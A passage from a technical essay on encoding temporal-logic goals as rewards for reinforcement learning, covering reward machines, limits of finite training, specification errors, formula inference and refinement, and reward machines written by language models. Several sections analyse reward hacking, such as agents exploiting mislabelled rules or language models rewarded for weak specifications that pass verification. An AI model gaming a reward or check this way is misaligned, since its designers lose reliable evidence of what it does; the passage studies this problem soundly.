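Schemes with a parameter close to 1 can similarly be seen as optimising a relaxed version of the formula at any fixed value of the parameter. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these relaxed versions are PAC-learnable. If so, the learner would have a guarantee for the relaxed formula but not for the original. Raising the parameter brings the relaxed formula closer to the original but makes learning harder. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and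 Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms for discounted rewards become increasingly unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

### Average rewards

The limit-average reward is what the average reward per step approaches as a run gets longer. It gives no extra weight to early steps, so it seems better suited to formulas about what happens forever. For "eventually reach the target", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 until the agent reaches the target and 1 at every step after that. The expected limit average then equals the probability of reaching the target. In the four-state MDP it is 0.5 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$, with no parameter to choose.

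But they also prove that no machine of this kind works for $\mathsf{GF}\,goal$ ("visit the goal infinitely often") if it reads only the labels. For example, a machine that gives 1 for each visit gives an average of only 0.01 to a policy that visits every hundred steps forever, but 0.99 to a policy that stays at the goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a dead end. More elaborate machines have the same problem because they have finitely many states, so a long enough gap between visits drives them into a loop in which they cannot distinguish rare visits from none. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the states and actions could succeed (their Open Problem 1).

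*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) concludes that maximising a derived reward does satisfy the formula, but the reward must have memory. For example, suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, and can either stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A single visit has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, so under any memoryless reward, a car that visits once and then stays put has the same average as one that never visits. Memoryless rewards fail here even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

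The translation rewards the agent for settling into a region where it will satisfy the formula. We first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The program finds the accepting end components of the product MDP and fixes one action for each state in them, so that an agent following these actions stays in the component and keeps visiting accepting states. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the fixed actions, and no further reward after any deviation. Without fixed actions, an agent could collect the reward by staying in a part of the component that has no accepting states.

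In the earlier three-cell example, moving right from the middle reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and the trap with probability 0.1. The fixed action after visiting the goal is "stay in the middle". The policy that visits the goal once and then stays has an average reward of 0.9, the same as its probability of satisfying the formula. The policy that keeps moving right has an average reward of 0.

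If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition seen so far and recalculates the components. The components it calculates can be wrong at first. If a robot has moved right several times without an accident, it may seem to have found a safe loop between the middle and the goal, and the machine may reward it for continuing. Sooner or later the robot falls into the trap and the rewards stop. The early mistakes don't matter because they don't affect the long-run average.

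The proof shows that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the best average equals the best probability. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability. This is consistent with the theorem that no robust reduction exists, because that theorem covers only robust rewards. Limit-average rewards are not robust, so an agent that misjudges the probabilities by 0.001 can choose the wrong policy.

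The machine can be very large because it has a separate memory state for each set of transitions it might have seen. With three cells, three automaton states and two actions, there are up to $2^{54}$ such sets, about $10^{16}$. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

#### Which open problems does this settle?

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy without knowing the probabilities, which settles Alur and colleagues' Open Problem 4. In round $k$, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor $1-1/k$, accuracy $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is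 optimal. Nobody can tell from the data when that round has been reached, and given the PAC results, no algorithm could provide a general bound on it.

Open Problem 2 is to find a faithful sampling-based reduction from LTL to rewards that does not depend on the transition probabilities. The 2024 work does not claim to solve it, but a solution seems to follow. Alur and colleagues show that combining an MDP with a reward machine gives a new MDP with an ordinary reward and the same optimal policies. Applying this to the 2024 reward machine gives such a reduction for average rewards. This appears to solve the problem as written, since it allows either average or discounted rewards. The question for discounted rewards alone remains open on this evidence, because the impossibility theorem rules out only robust reductions. A faithful but non-robust reduction might still exist, but it would give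 no guarantee for an agent whose policy is slightly suboptimal.

#### A smaller machine with stronger assumptions

Kazemi and colleagues avoid the enormous machine by restricting both the environment and the formula. Their main assumptions are:

- The MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy.
- The formula is an absolute liveness property, meaning that if a run satisfies it, the run still does so after any finite sequence of steps is added at the beginning.
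- The automaton is "good for MDPs", meaning that its guesses never reduce the best achievable probability of satisfaction.

$\mathsf{F}\,goal$ and $\mathsf{GF}\,goal$ are absolute liveness properties. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$ is not, because adding a visit to the trap at the start of a satisfying run violates it. The method also does not cover the three-cell environment, because the robot cannot leave the trap. It therefore suits a robot that patrols indefinitely and can recover from its mistakes, but not one that can fail permanently.

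The reward is again 1 for each accepting transition, the same reward that caused the trouble with the two policies at the start. It works here because the agent never has to accept a permanent risk to get more frequent rewards. The agent can leave a part of the environment with a lower average reward for a better one. The best probability of satisfying the formula here is always either 0 or 1.

The automaton could still get stuck after a bad guess, so the agent can reset it to its starting state at a penalty. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, every average-optimal policy that depends only on the current product state satisfies the formula as often as possible. The proof uses a penalty of more than $1/p_{min}$, where $p_{min}$ is a lower bound on how often such policies reset if they keep resetting forever. If some policy resets once every thousand steps, the penalty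 must exceed 1,000. The threshold again depends on the unknown probabilities, so their convergence theorem guarantees success "for a suitable value of $c$", where $c$ is the reward for a reset.

Policies with unlimited memory can also avoid the penalty. Kazemi and colleagues describe one for the formula $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, which requires the agent to eventually stay in $a$ forever. The agent sees $a$ once and resets, then sees it twice and resets, and so on. The resets become so rare that they do not affect the average, so the policy gets the highest possible reward while violating the formula. Standard algorithms would not learn such a policy, because they store one action per product state. But the reward is still not faithful under the strict definition, which covers all optimal policies.

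### What finite training can guarantee

Every training run stops eventually, so a guarantee about the limit is not enough to show that the resulting policy is good. What the designer can conclude about that policy depends mostly on what they knew or assumed beforehand.

| Situation | What holds after a known, finite amount of training |
|---|---|
| Non-finitary LTL formula, nothing known about the probabilities | No general guarantee (Yang and colleagues) |
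| Finitary formula | Close to optimal, with the chosen confidence |
| Known lower bound on the possible transition probabilities, or a suitable time horizon | Close to optimal, with the chosen confidence |
| Discounted scheme with a fixed parameter | At best, close to optimal for the relaxed formula |
| Average-reward translation of 2024 | Nothing by a known time; optimal from some unknown round onwards |

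Even modest knowledge can help a lot. In the environment with two actions, if the designer knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, 161 samples are enough to find the right action with 90% confidence. An engineer who knows how often a gripper slips or a sensor fails may be able to provide such a bound.

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still report a bound on its policy's error. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Ashok and others (2019) that runs for a set time and then returns a policy with such a bound. In the worst case the bound is 1, which is uninformative, but the user then knows that the policy has no guarantee.

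Testing the trained policy on the real system does not solve the problem, because it also relies on a finite number of samples. Suppose a robot has to stay safe forever, and its policy carries an unknown accident risk of 0.0003 per step. A test of 1,000 steps will show no accident about 74% of the time, although the robot will eventually have one with probability 1. To conclude that the robot is safe for its working life, the tester has to specify how long that life is and run far more steps than that, or have a model that rules out an accident.

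## Does the formula say what the designer wants?

All the guarantees so far take the formula as given. If the formula is wrong, a reward that faithfully encodes it teaches the agent the same error, and the trained policy still passes a check against that formula.

Suppose a robot has to cross a house to reach a goal without entering a trap, and a vase stands in the hallway. The designer writes $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$ and forgets the vase. The hallway route knocks the vase over every time and satisfies the formula with probability 1. The other route spares the vase but passes close to the trap, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. If the reward faithfully encodes the formula, the optimal policy is to take the hallway. More training only makes the robot more likely to learn this policy, and a model checker would confirm that the policy satisfies the formula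 with probability 1.

### Missing requirements, vacuity and wrong labels

The formula lacks a requirement about the vase, and the labels may lack any information about it too. If no atomic proposition refers to the vase, a run that breaks it and a run that leaves it intact can have exactly the same labels, in which case any formula satisfied by one is also satisfied by the other. The designer then has to add a proposition before rewording the formula can help.

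A formula can also hold vacuously, meaning that it is true for a reason unrelated to the behaviour the designer had in mind. Take "every pickup is followed by a delivery", or $\mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,deliver)$. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies this with probability 1, so standing still is an optimal policy. Adding $\mathsf{F}\,pickup$ closes the loophole. A model checker can find such cases by testing whether the trained policy also satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg pickup$. If it does, the part of the formula about deliveries had no effect. (The racing-car property with apparently contradictory conditions would be vacuous in a stronger sense, since no car could ever trigger it.)

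A label is wrong if it marks a proposition true when what the proposition describes has not happened. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a "translation function" that turns each step into a symbol, an automaton that reads the symbols, and a function that assigns a cost to each automaton state. One of its rules forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. For simulated robots, the translation function labels every negative joint action "left" and every positive one "right", however small. A joint that trembles by a thousandth of its range therefore counts as dithering, even if the automaton and the cost are correct.

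The same rule also omits a requirement, because a joint that moves two steps left, then two steps right, and repeats this forever never produces the forbidden pattern. An agent trained to avoid the penalty could learn to do this. Unlike sensor noise in partially observed environments, this kind of label fault is the same every time, so an agent can learn to rely on it.

#### Testing a formula on bad runs

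Weak specifications are a similar problem in software verification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the guarantee "ensures true" passes for any code. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write better specifications by testing each one on outputs the code could never produce.

Their example is a method that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. On the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 5. The test suite replaces this output with 14, 100 and 3 in turn, and replaces the output for the empty list with 99. One candidate specification applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The code satisfies it, but it rejects only the 3 among the four wrong outputs. Another candidate also requires the result to be an element of the list, and it rejects every wrong output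 except the 99 for the empty list.

A 7-billion-parameter model whose training reward included the fraction of rejected outputs did better than one trained only to imitate examples. On an unfamiliar benchmark, its verification success was 50% higher in relative terms, and its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher.

A designer can test a formula in the same way by writing down a few bad runs and checking that the formula rejects them. The formula for the house rejects "stand still forever" and "reach the goal, then enter the trap", but accepts "break the vase, then reach the goal". Huang and colleagues can generate wrong outputs automatically because the finished code defines the right ones, and they note that their measure does not infer any intent that is absent from the code. But reinforcement learning has no finished policy to compare with, so a person has to think of the bad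 runs, and someone who forgot the vase when writing the formula may forget it again when writing the tests.

### How wrong can a formula be?

In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the formula is a hackable proxy for what the designer wants, because it ranks the two routes through the house in the opposite order from the designer.

A nearly correct formula is almost never safe under their definition. Suppose the best policy succeeds in every run by both the formula and the designer's standard, and the worst fails in every run by both. A third policy satisfies the formula in 95% of runs but breaks the vase in some of them, so the designer is happy with only 90% of runs. A fourth policy chooses at random at the start of each run, following the best policy with probability 0.92 and the worst otherwise, so it scores 92% by both standards. The third policy therefore ranks above the fourth by the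 formula but below it by the designer's standard. The same reversal occurs however small the gap between the third policy's two scores, because some mixture of the best and worst policies scores inside that gap.

Skalse and colleagues use this argument for pairs of reward functions when policies may have memory. It requires only that the score of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their scores, so it also applies to the probability of satisfying a formula. They need a longer proof for rewards and memoryless policies. They also show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help.

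The reversal in this example is mild, since the designer loses only two percentage points. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and suggest counting only reversals larger than some tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the coin-toss example would no longer count as hacking, but the hallway route still would. They also note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

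For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic memoryless ones, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. In another version of the house-cleaning example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values each room at 1 is safe. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3). Whether a designer can safely leave out a detail therefore depends on how much the detail matters compared with everything the proxy includes.

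Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. If the proxy reward is a formula, checking the policy against that formula is not enough, because the check has the same faults as the reward. Validation needs an independent source of information about what the designer wants.

Checking the formula against ordinary good behaviour may not be enough either. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking only for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. If the base policy in the house is a careful robot that always avoids the hallway, the formula classifies every run as the designer would. The formula then looks perfect, but training on it still produces a robot that breaks the vase.

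### Inferring a formula from runs

If the designer finds it hard to write the formula, a program can try to infer it from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person or machine doing the task. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the atomic propositions and a maximum size for the formula. The size is the number of symbols in its syntax tree.
2. Collect runs and mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable.
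3. Generate formulas from small to large, and discard any that rejects an acceptable run or accepts an unacceptable one. The formulas that remain are called the version space.
4. Return one of the remaining formulas, usually the smallest.

The difficulty is that many formulas remain. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a robot whose user wants a delivery after each pickup, with no other pickup in between. The user accepts a run with a pickup and then a delivery, and rejects a run in which both happen at a single step. At least four formulas fit these examples:

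| Formula (over finite runs) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\neg deliver$ | No delivery at the first step |
| $\mathsf{X}\,deliver$ | A delivery at the second step |
| $\mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,deliver)$ | Each pickup has a delivery at the very next step |
| $\mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg pickup\ \mathsf{U}\ deliver))$ | What the user wants |

The smallest formula is $\neg deliver$, which is useless as a description of the task because an agent trained on it would only have to avoid delivering anything at the first step.

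#### Asking about the right runs

Roy and Huang's program narrows the set of candidate formulas by showing runs to the user. It searches for a run that satisfies either its current best formula or a rival, but not both. The user says whether that run is acceptable, and the program discards every formula inconsistent with the answer. If no run distinguishes the two formulas, they are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without consulting the user.

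At one point in the example, the best formula is $\mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\mathsf{X}\,deliver)$, which requires only some later delivery after each pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects this run, which rules out this formula but not the intended one. The program needs 20 answers in total, or 16 if the user also gives a hint in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup.

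The tests used 36 known formulas, 20 over arbitrary runs and 16 in small environments such as a taxi grid and an office. A simulated user answered every question correctly. When the program compared its best formula with every other remaining candidate, it found a formula equivalent to the correct one in all 180 trials. It needed ten initial examples and an average of 6.2 further answers for arbitrary runs, or 2.5 in the environments. A shortcut that checks only three other candidates before stopping had an error rate of 8% on arbitrary runs and 50% in the environments.

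Random testing missed most of the errors in the environments. Roy and Huang tested each formula from the shortcut on fresh random runs. If 60 runs all agree with a formula, one can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most 5% of runs from the same source. Across four versions of the shortcut, these tests caught all 44 formulas that were wrong for arbitrary runs, but only 3 of the 135 that were wrong in the environments. The undetected formulas each misjudged at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs.

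That error rate is reassuring for a program that monitors random behaviour, but not for one that generates rewards, because a trained agent does not act at random. If the misjudged runs include an easier way to satisfy the wrong formula, the agent may learn to produce them every time, and the error rate could rise from 0.2% before training to 100% after it.

A formula that is right in one environment may be wrong in another. In the taxi grid, "eventually drop off the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, then drop them off" are equivalent because a drop-off is impossible without a pickup, so no question about this grid can distinguish them. In a version where the passenger starts in the taxi, the first is easy to satisfy, but the second may be impossible.

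Users also have to answer correctly. The program discards every formula that contradicts an answer, so a single mistake can remove the right formula permanently. Wrong hints can cause failures too. When the program used them to narrow the search, it found the right formula in only 58 to 74 of 100 runs on arbitrary sequences. It avoided this problem when it used hints only to decide which formulas to compare first. Roy and Huang leave tests with real users and wrong answers to future work.

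Even the intended formula may not fully specify the task. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies the formula about pickups and deliveries, so a user who wants to train an agent with that formula still has to notice that $\mathsf{F}\,pickup$ is missing.

#### When every example is a demonstration

Demonstrations usually contain only acceptable runs, which makes inference harder. The formula "true" accepts all of them, and so does a very long formula that accepts only those runs. Some demonstrations may also contain mistakes. If a demonstrator tries to avoid a wet patch of floor but slips into it once in 20 runs, the strict procedure above discards "never enter the wet patch".

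A statistical comparison can help with both problems by asking how much more often the demonstrator satisfies a formula than random behaviour would. Suppose random driving avoids the wet patch 30% of the time, and we expect a demonstrator who wants to avoid it to succeed 95% of the time. Compared with random driving, the intention to avoid the patch makes each successful demonstration about 3.2 times as likely (0.95/0.3) and the one slip about 0.07 times as likely (0.05/0.7). For all 20 runs together, the ratio is

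$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.3}\right)^{19} \times \frac{0.05}{0.7} \approx 2 \times 10^8$$

The evidence strongly favours the requirement despite the slip. This comparison provides no evidence for the formula "true" because random behaviour always satisfies it.

But the method cannot distinguish a requirement from a habit. Suppose the demonstrator also took the left corridor in all 20 runs, while random driving would do so half the time. The ratio for "always take the left corridor" is $(0.95/0.5)^{20}$, or about 380,000, even though the demonstrator may just have been standing nearer to that corridor. More demonstrations from the same person would make the false requirement look even more certain. Asking one question, whether a run through the right corridor is acceptable, would settle it.

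#### Adding a formula to the demonstrations

A formula can also supply information missing from the demonstrations. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017) studied learning from demonstrations when the designer also gives the learner such high-level side information.

Suppose a hospital robot learns to carry trays from demonstrations recorded at night, when the corridors are empty. All the demonstrations are fast, so the robot learns to drive fast. The designer adds $\mathsf{G}(person \rightarrow slow)$, which requires the robot to be slow whenever a person is present. One method is to run the formula's automaton alongside the environment and look for the policy that best matches the demonstrations among those that satisfy the formula with high enough probability. The demonstrations then determine the route and the speed in empty corridors, and the formula limits the speed when a person is present.

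The recordings cannot confirm that the added formula is right. No person appears in them, so they vacuously satisfy both $\mathsf{G}(person \rightarrow slow)$ and $\mathsf{G}(person \rightarrow \neg slow)$. Demonstrations cannot reveal a designer's mistake about a situation they never cover.

### Refining a formula after training fails

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, start with a formula that is logically correct but too coarse for an agent to learn from. Their program, AutoSpec, uses a specification language in which every task breaks down into steps of the form "reach this region while staying in that one". A graph represents the task, with regions as nodes and steps as edges. An existing algorithm learns a policy for each edge. When a policy succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries four repairs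 in turn:

- It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe region.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along the successful runs.
- It restricts the starting region to the side from which runs tend to succeed.
- It adds a detour through another region already in the graph.

In one test, the goal region on a grid of nine rooms included part of a blocked room where the agent got trapped. The first repair removed the blocked part, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. On a randomised grid of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to repair an edge. With another learning algorithm, which spread its exploration across all edges at once, several edges had no successes, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

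Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This rules out making a task easier by weakening it. It also means the method is not designed to find missing requirements. If the original specification allows the robot to break the vase, the refined one may allow it too.

The theorem does not show that the removed runs were unwanted. The designer may need the robot to enter the blocked room, and someone may have closed its door by accident. AutoSpec would remove the room from the goal, and the higher success rate would hide the problem. A person has to check what the program removed and decide whether it mattered.

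Restricting the starting region needs particular care because it can raise the success rate without improving the policy. In the test of this repair, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Excluding half the starting states would produce the same rise if the policy always failed from those states and succeeded 80% of the time from the others. The gain is real if an earlier step can steer the robot into the restricted region, but if the environment decides where the robot starts, the rate is higher only because it omits the hard cases.

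The repaired regions can also keep the fault that AutoSpec is meant to remove. AutoSpec takes the convex hull of the states that successful runs reached, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the agent succeeds at four points around a trap, the hull includes the trap.

### Reward machines written by language models

Language models can write the whole specification from a description in ordinary language. In *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a reward machine, the Python code for its labels, and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the result and the first revises it, over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round. The agent then trains on the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's reward.

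The machines helped agents learn. On three long tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, agents that used them came close to the maximum reward, while all the baselines failed. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, an agent with a generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent without a machine made little progress. Each result is an average over three training runs.

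Castanyer and colleagues also report where a person had to step in:

| Environment | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| Finding a key and opening a door | None in the design; a person confirmed the result |
| Unlocking a door and picking up an object | Pointed out that the agent might drop the key |
| Corridor with a hidden key | Asked for more intermediate rewards |
| Moving a blocking object first | None |
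| Mining a diamond | None |
| Robot arm tasks | Rescaled the rewards |
| 1,000 generated grid tasks | None; another language model judged the results |

The dropped key is an example of a label fault. The first machine had no transition back from the state meaning "the agent has the key", so it stayed in that state after the agent dropped the key. With the robot arm, the events were right but the reward values were wrong. The agent learned to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, and a person changed the values until the agent moved on.

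A Qwen model judged the machines generated for the 1,000 grid tasks. Larger generating models did better, and the paper's example of a strong one is also a Qwen model. None of the machines involved human intervention. A judge that shares a generator's misunderstandings could approve the faulty machines that result, so the scores are weak evidence that the machines match the tasks.

The paper also contains a claim about faithfulness. It considers machines in which no cycle has a positive total reward, and in which the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. It then claims that every optimal policy for the machine is optimal for the original task. A simple example contradicts this if outcomes are random. Suppose a machine gives 0.8 for picking up a key and 1 for opening the door. The agent can take a worn key that is always available but works half the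 time, or search for a good key that it finds with probability 0.6 and that always works. Without discounting, the expected rewards are

$$\text{worn key: } 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.3 \qquad \text{good key: } 0.6 \times (0.8 + 1) = 1.08$$

The reward machine gives more reward for using the worn key, though the good key opens the door more often. The machine for the dropped-key task gave only 0.1 for picking up the key, and with that value in this task, the good key would earn more. But the general claim needs a stronger condition, and the published argument is only a sketch.

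Castanyer and colleagues suggest that future systems could use formal verification to correct their own machines. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes such a loop but does not test it. A language model drafts a temporal-logic formula and a program that models the environment. A model checker then checks the program against the formula and reports any counterexamples. The language model revises its draft, and the agent gathers more experience.

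This comparison can miss omissions because the language model writes both the formula and the model. If it leaves the vase out of both, the two still agree. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when verification succeeds, which could encourage weak formulas that pass easily, as happened in *Re:Form*. Requiring each new formula to imply the old one, as in AutoSpec, would prevent this weakening, but it would also rule out some legitimate changes. In Delgrange's example, a blocked corridor invalidates part of a delivery robot's specification. If the old formula requires the robot to use that corridor, no formula that implies it can be satisfied either. A person then has to decide which requirement to give up.

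### Are formulas easier to check than rewards?

The usual reply to these problems is that a formula, unlike a table of numbers, at least lets people see what they have asked for. Castanyer and colleagues describe their generated machines as easy to interpret and modify, and the fact that a person noticed the missing transition for the dropped key supports this. A reader can also spot the mistake in a condition that limits a pole's angle on only one side, but the researchers who published that condition missed it.

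Short formulas can be hard to tell apart. Both of these seem to mean that a delivery follows every pickup:

$$\mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,deliver) \qquad \mathsf{G}(pickup \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\mathsf{X}\,deliver)$$

The first formula accepts a run whose only step is a simultaneous pickup and delivery, and the second rejects it. Both accept two pickups followed by a single delivery, which Roy and Huang's user did not want. Roy and Huang assume that non-experts cannot judge whether a formula captures exactly what they mean, so their program asks users only to judge runs and answer plain-language questions about the behaviour they want. They cite Greenman and others' 2023 study of common misconceptions about LTL as evidence that formalising a task is error-prone.

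A user study could test the reply directly by planting the same faults in a formula and in a numerical reward, giving each to a different group of designers, and counting the faults each group finds. The study should also include a third group of people who see only example runs, since they may find faults that the other two groups miss. In 2025, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan took a step towards comparing goals and rewards as ways of specifying an objective.

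The case for formulas is stronger when designers test them than when they read them. A formula can be checked against a single run, whereas a return of 3.2 means little until it is compared with the return of another run. A program can also find the shortest run on which two formulas give different verdicts, and someone who has never seen temporal logic can say which verdict is right. This works only if the person can see everything that matters in the run. If the display leaves out the vase because no label mentions it, the person will approve a run in which the vase is broken.

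## Why verification of reward design is still rare

Designers can test a reward or a formula before training, often with a little arithmetic or a few example runs, but few published studies do so. MoVEMo checked a driving reward and Mungojerrie tests whole reward schemes, but the evidence suggests that researchers have verified rewards only on small models.

### What the surveys cover

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues sort work on learning into five frameworks, from reinforcement learning to imitation of demonstrations. The verification methods they cover aim to prove that a neural controller's runs satisfy a formula, or to catch runs that violate it. For future work on verification, they suggest larger policy networks, weaker guarantees that scale better, and the repair of faulty networks, but they do not mention checking rewards. They discuss rewards mainly in the part on learning,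 where they recount how Hahn and colleagues refuted the claim about the Rabin scheme.

In the "RL Verification" paragraph of their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a vast literature on verifying trained policies and call this work orthogonal to learning from specifications. The paragraph does not mention verifying rewards.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zoellner (2024) looked for ways to validate rewards for self-driving cars and found no comprehensive framework apart from the eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues. They call for an automatic framework because it is impractical to work out by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a setting as complex as driving. MoVEMo had checked a reward for a simulated racing car six years earlier. Either they missed it or they did not consider it comprehensive.

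Gu cites this review and proposes model checking as a step towards such a framework. In the test scenario, a car must turn left at a junction and drive to a goal area. A reward automaton keeps three running totals, for safety, progress and comfort. All three grow at the same rate in normal driving. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stop growing, so progress cannot make up for danger. Before training starts, the model checker Uppaal tests properties of this automaton together with a model of the car. The checks took less than 20 seconds. Gu reports that they helped to expose wrong weights that made the accumulated reward for progress exceed the punishment for unsafe driving.

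The printed design still has faults that further properties would catch. On a collision, the automaton divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. A total of 50 drops to 0.5, but if a long time near an obstacle has brought the total down to −50, the crash raises it to −0.5. Gu notes that the collision rule is unnecessary if a shield blocks collisions. Gu also used the automaton to choose the weights of an ordinary reward function. This function gives 10 for each safe step and an extra 100 for each step of progress inside the goal area, so one such step makes up for ten unsafe ones, which contradicts the stated priority of safety over progress.

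Gu describes this kind of verification as a first attempt and does not cite MoVEMo, the closest earlier work, which used the same model checker on the same kind of reward. Even a specialist can miss related work when searching the literature, because authors may write about validating, testing or sanity-checking a reward, or call the reward a cost function. A search for "reward verification" would not find those papers.

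One study that verifies a reward design is enough to refute the claim that nobody has done it, but failed searches cannot prove that there are no others. Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many studies are missing. If one finds 6 studies and the other finds 5, with 2 in common, the usual estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. If the two lists have nothing in common, the total could be much larger. The absence of reward verification from the surveys is better evidence for a narrower claim, that researchers do not yet treat it as a topic of its own.

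### The missing model

The most obvious explanation is that a model checker needs a model of the environment, and people mostly use RL when they don't have one. Jothimurugan and colleagues define their problem without such a model. The learner can access the environment only through a simulator with two commands, one that resets the environment and one that carries out an action and returns the next state.

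The safety guidance in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) includes a stage in which a separate team verifies the trained agent with tests and formal methods. It also accepts that the team may be unable to produce a formal model, but recommends trying because the attempt itself makes people explore the problem.

Even when a model exists, it may not match the agent's training environment. With *COOL-MC* (2022), a tool that combines training and model checking, an expert writes the formal model separately. Nothing guarantees a formal relation between that model and the training environment, so a reward could pass a check on the model and still fail in training.

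But the lack of a model can't be the main reason. Most ways of verifying policies also need a model, yet the literature on policy verification is vast. And some researchers who have a model, such as Gross and Spieker, still check only the policy.

A simulator also allows some checks without any knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose the designer writes three simple policies by hand: a careful one, a reckless one and one that stands still. Running each of them many times gives an estimate of its average return and of how often it satisfies the formula over a fixed number of steps. If the return ranks the reckless policy above the careful one and the formula ranks them the other way round, the reward is suspect. To estimate a success rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires

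$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

runs per policy, however many states the environment has. For a simulator that completes a hundred runs per second, this takes about three minutes. The test covers only the policies that the designer thought of, so it can expose a bad reward but cannot prove that a reward is faithful.

### Sixty-four million combinations

Another explanation is that the number of states grows too fast. Suppose a driving reward depends on six signals: the car's speed, its position in the lane, its angle to the road, the distance to the car ahead, that car's speed, and the damage so far. With 20 possible values for each signal, there are $20^6$, or 64 million, combinations. The table shows how long going through all of them would take at a million per second, and how that time changes with a finer grid or more signals.

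| Signals | Values per signal | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 64 seconds |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1 billion | 68 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 10.2 trillion | 119 days |

If the reward depends on a camera image, checking every possible input is infeasible. For a small grayscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has almost 17,000 digits.

Manganaris and colleagues write that discrete models of continuous environments are prone to combinatorial explosion, and that researchers increasingly prefer numerical methods that scale better. In earlier experiments with the driving tool that Gu extends, the time needed to compute a safe controller rose exponentially with the length of the drive.

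A coarser grid reduces the number of combinations but can make the result wrong. Gu deliberately kept one decimal place instead of four and made the sensor readings less frequent. In two of the three settings tested, the car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the safety threshold allowed, even though a shield computed from the model was controlling it.

However, many reward properties can be verified without searching every combination of inputs. Suppose the six-signal reward is the sum of three terms, each of which depends on two signals that the others don't use. Each term then has only 400 possible inputs. To prove that the total is always negative under some condition on the inputs, the designer can find the largest value of each term under that condition and check that the three values add up to less than zero, provided the condition restricts each term's inputs separately. This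 takes at most 1,200 evaluations instead of 64 million. If the terms share signals, the sum of the largest values is still a valid upper limit, but it may be higher than any total the reward can reach, so the check may fail even when the property holds.

This shortcut fits many published rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed add up terms for goals such as safety, progress and comfort. The shortcut does not help with faithfulness, which depends on sums over whole runs and therefore on how the signals change together. State-space growth thus explains the lack of faithfulness checks on large environments well, but it explains the lack of simple property checks poorly.

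### Is there anything left to check?

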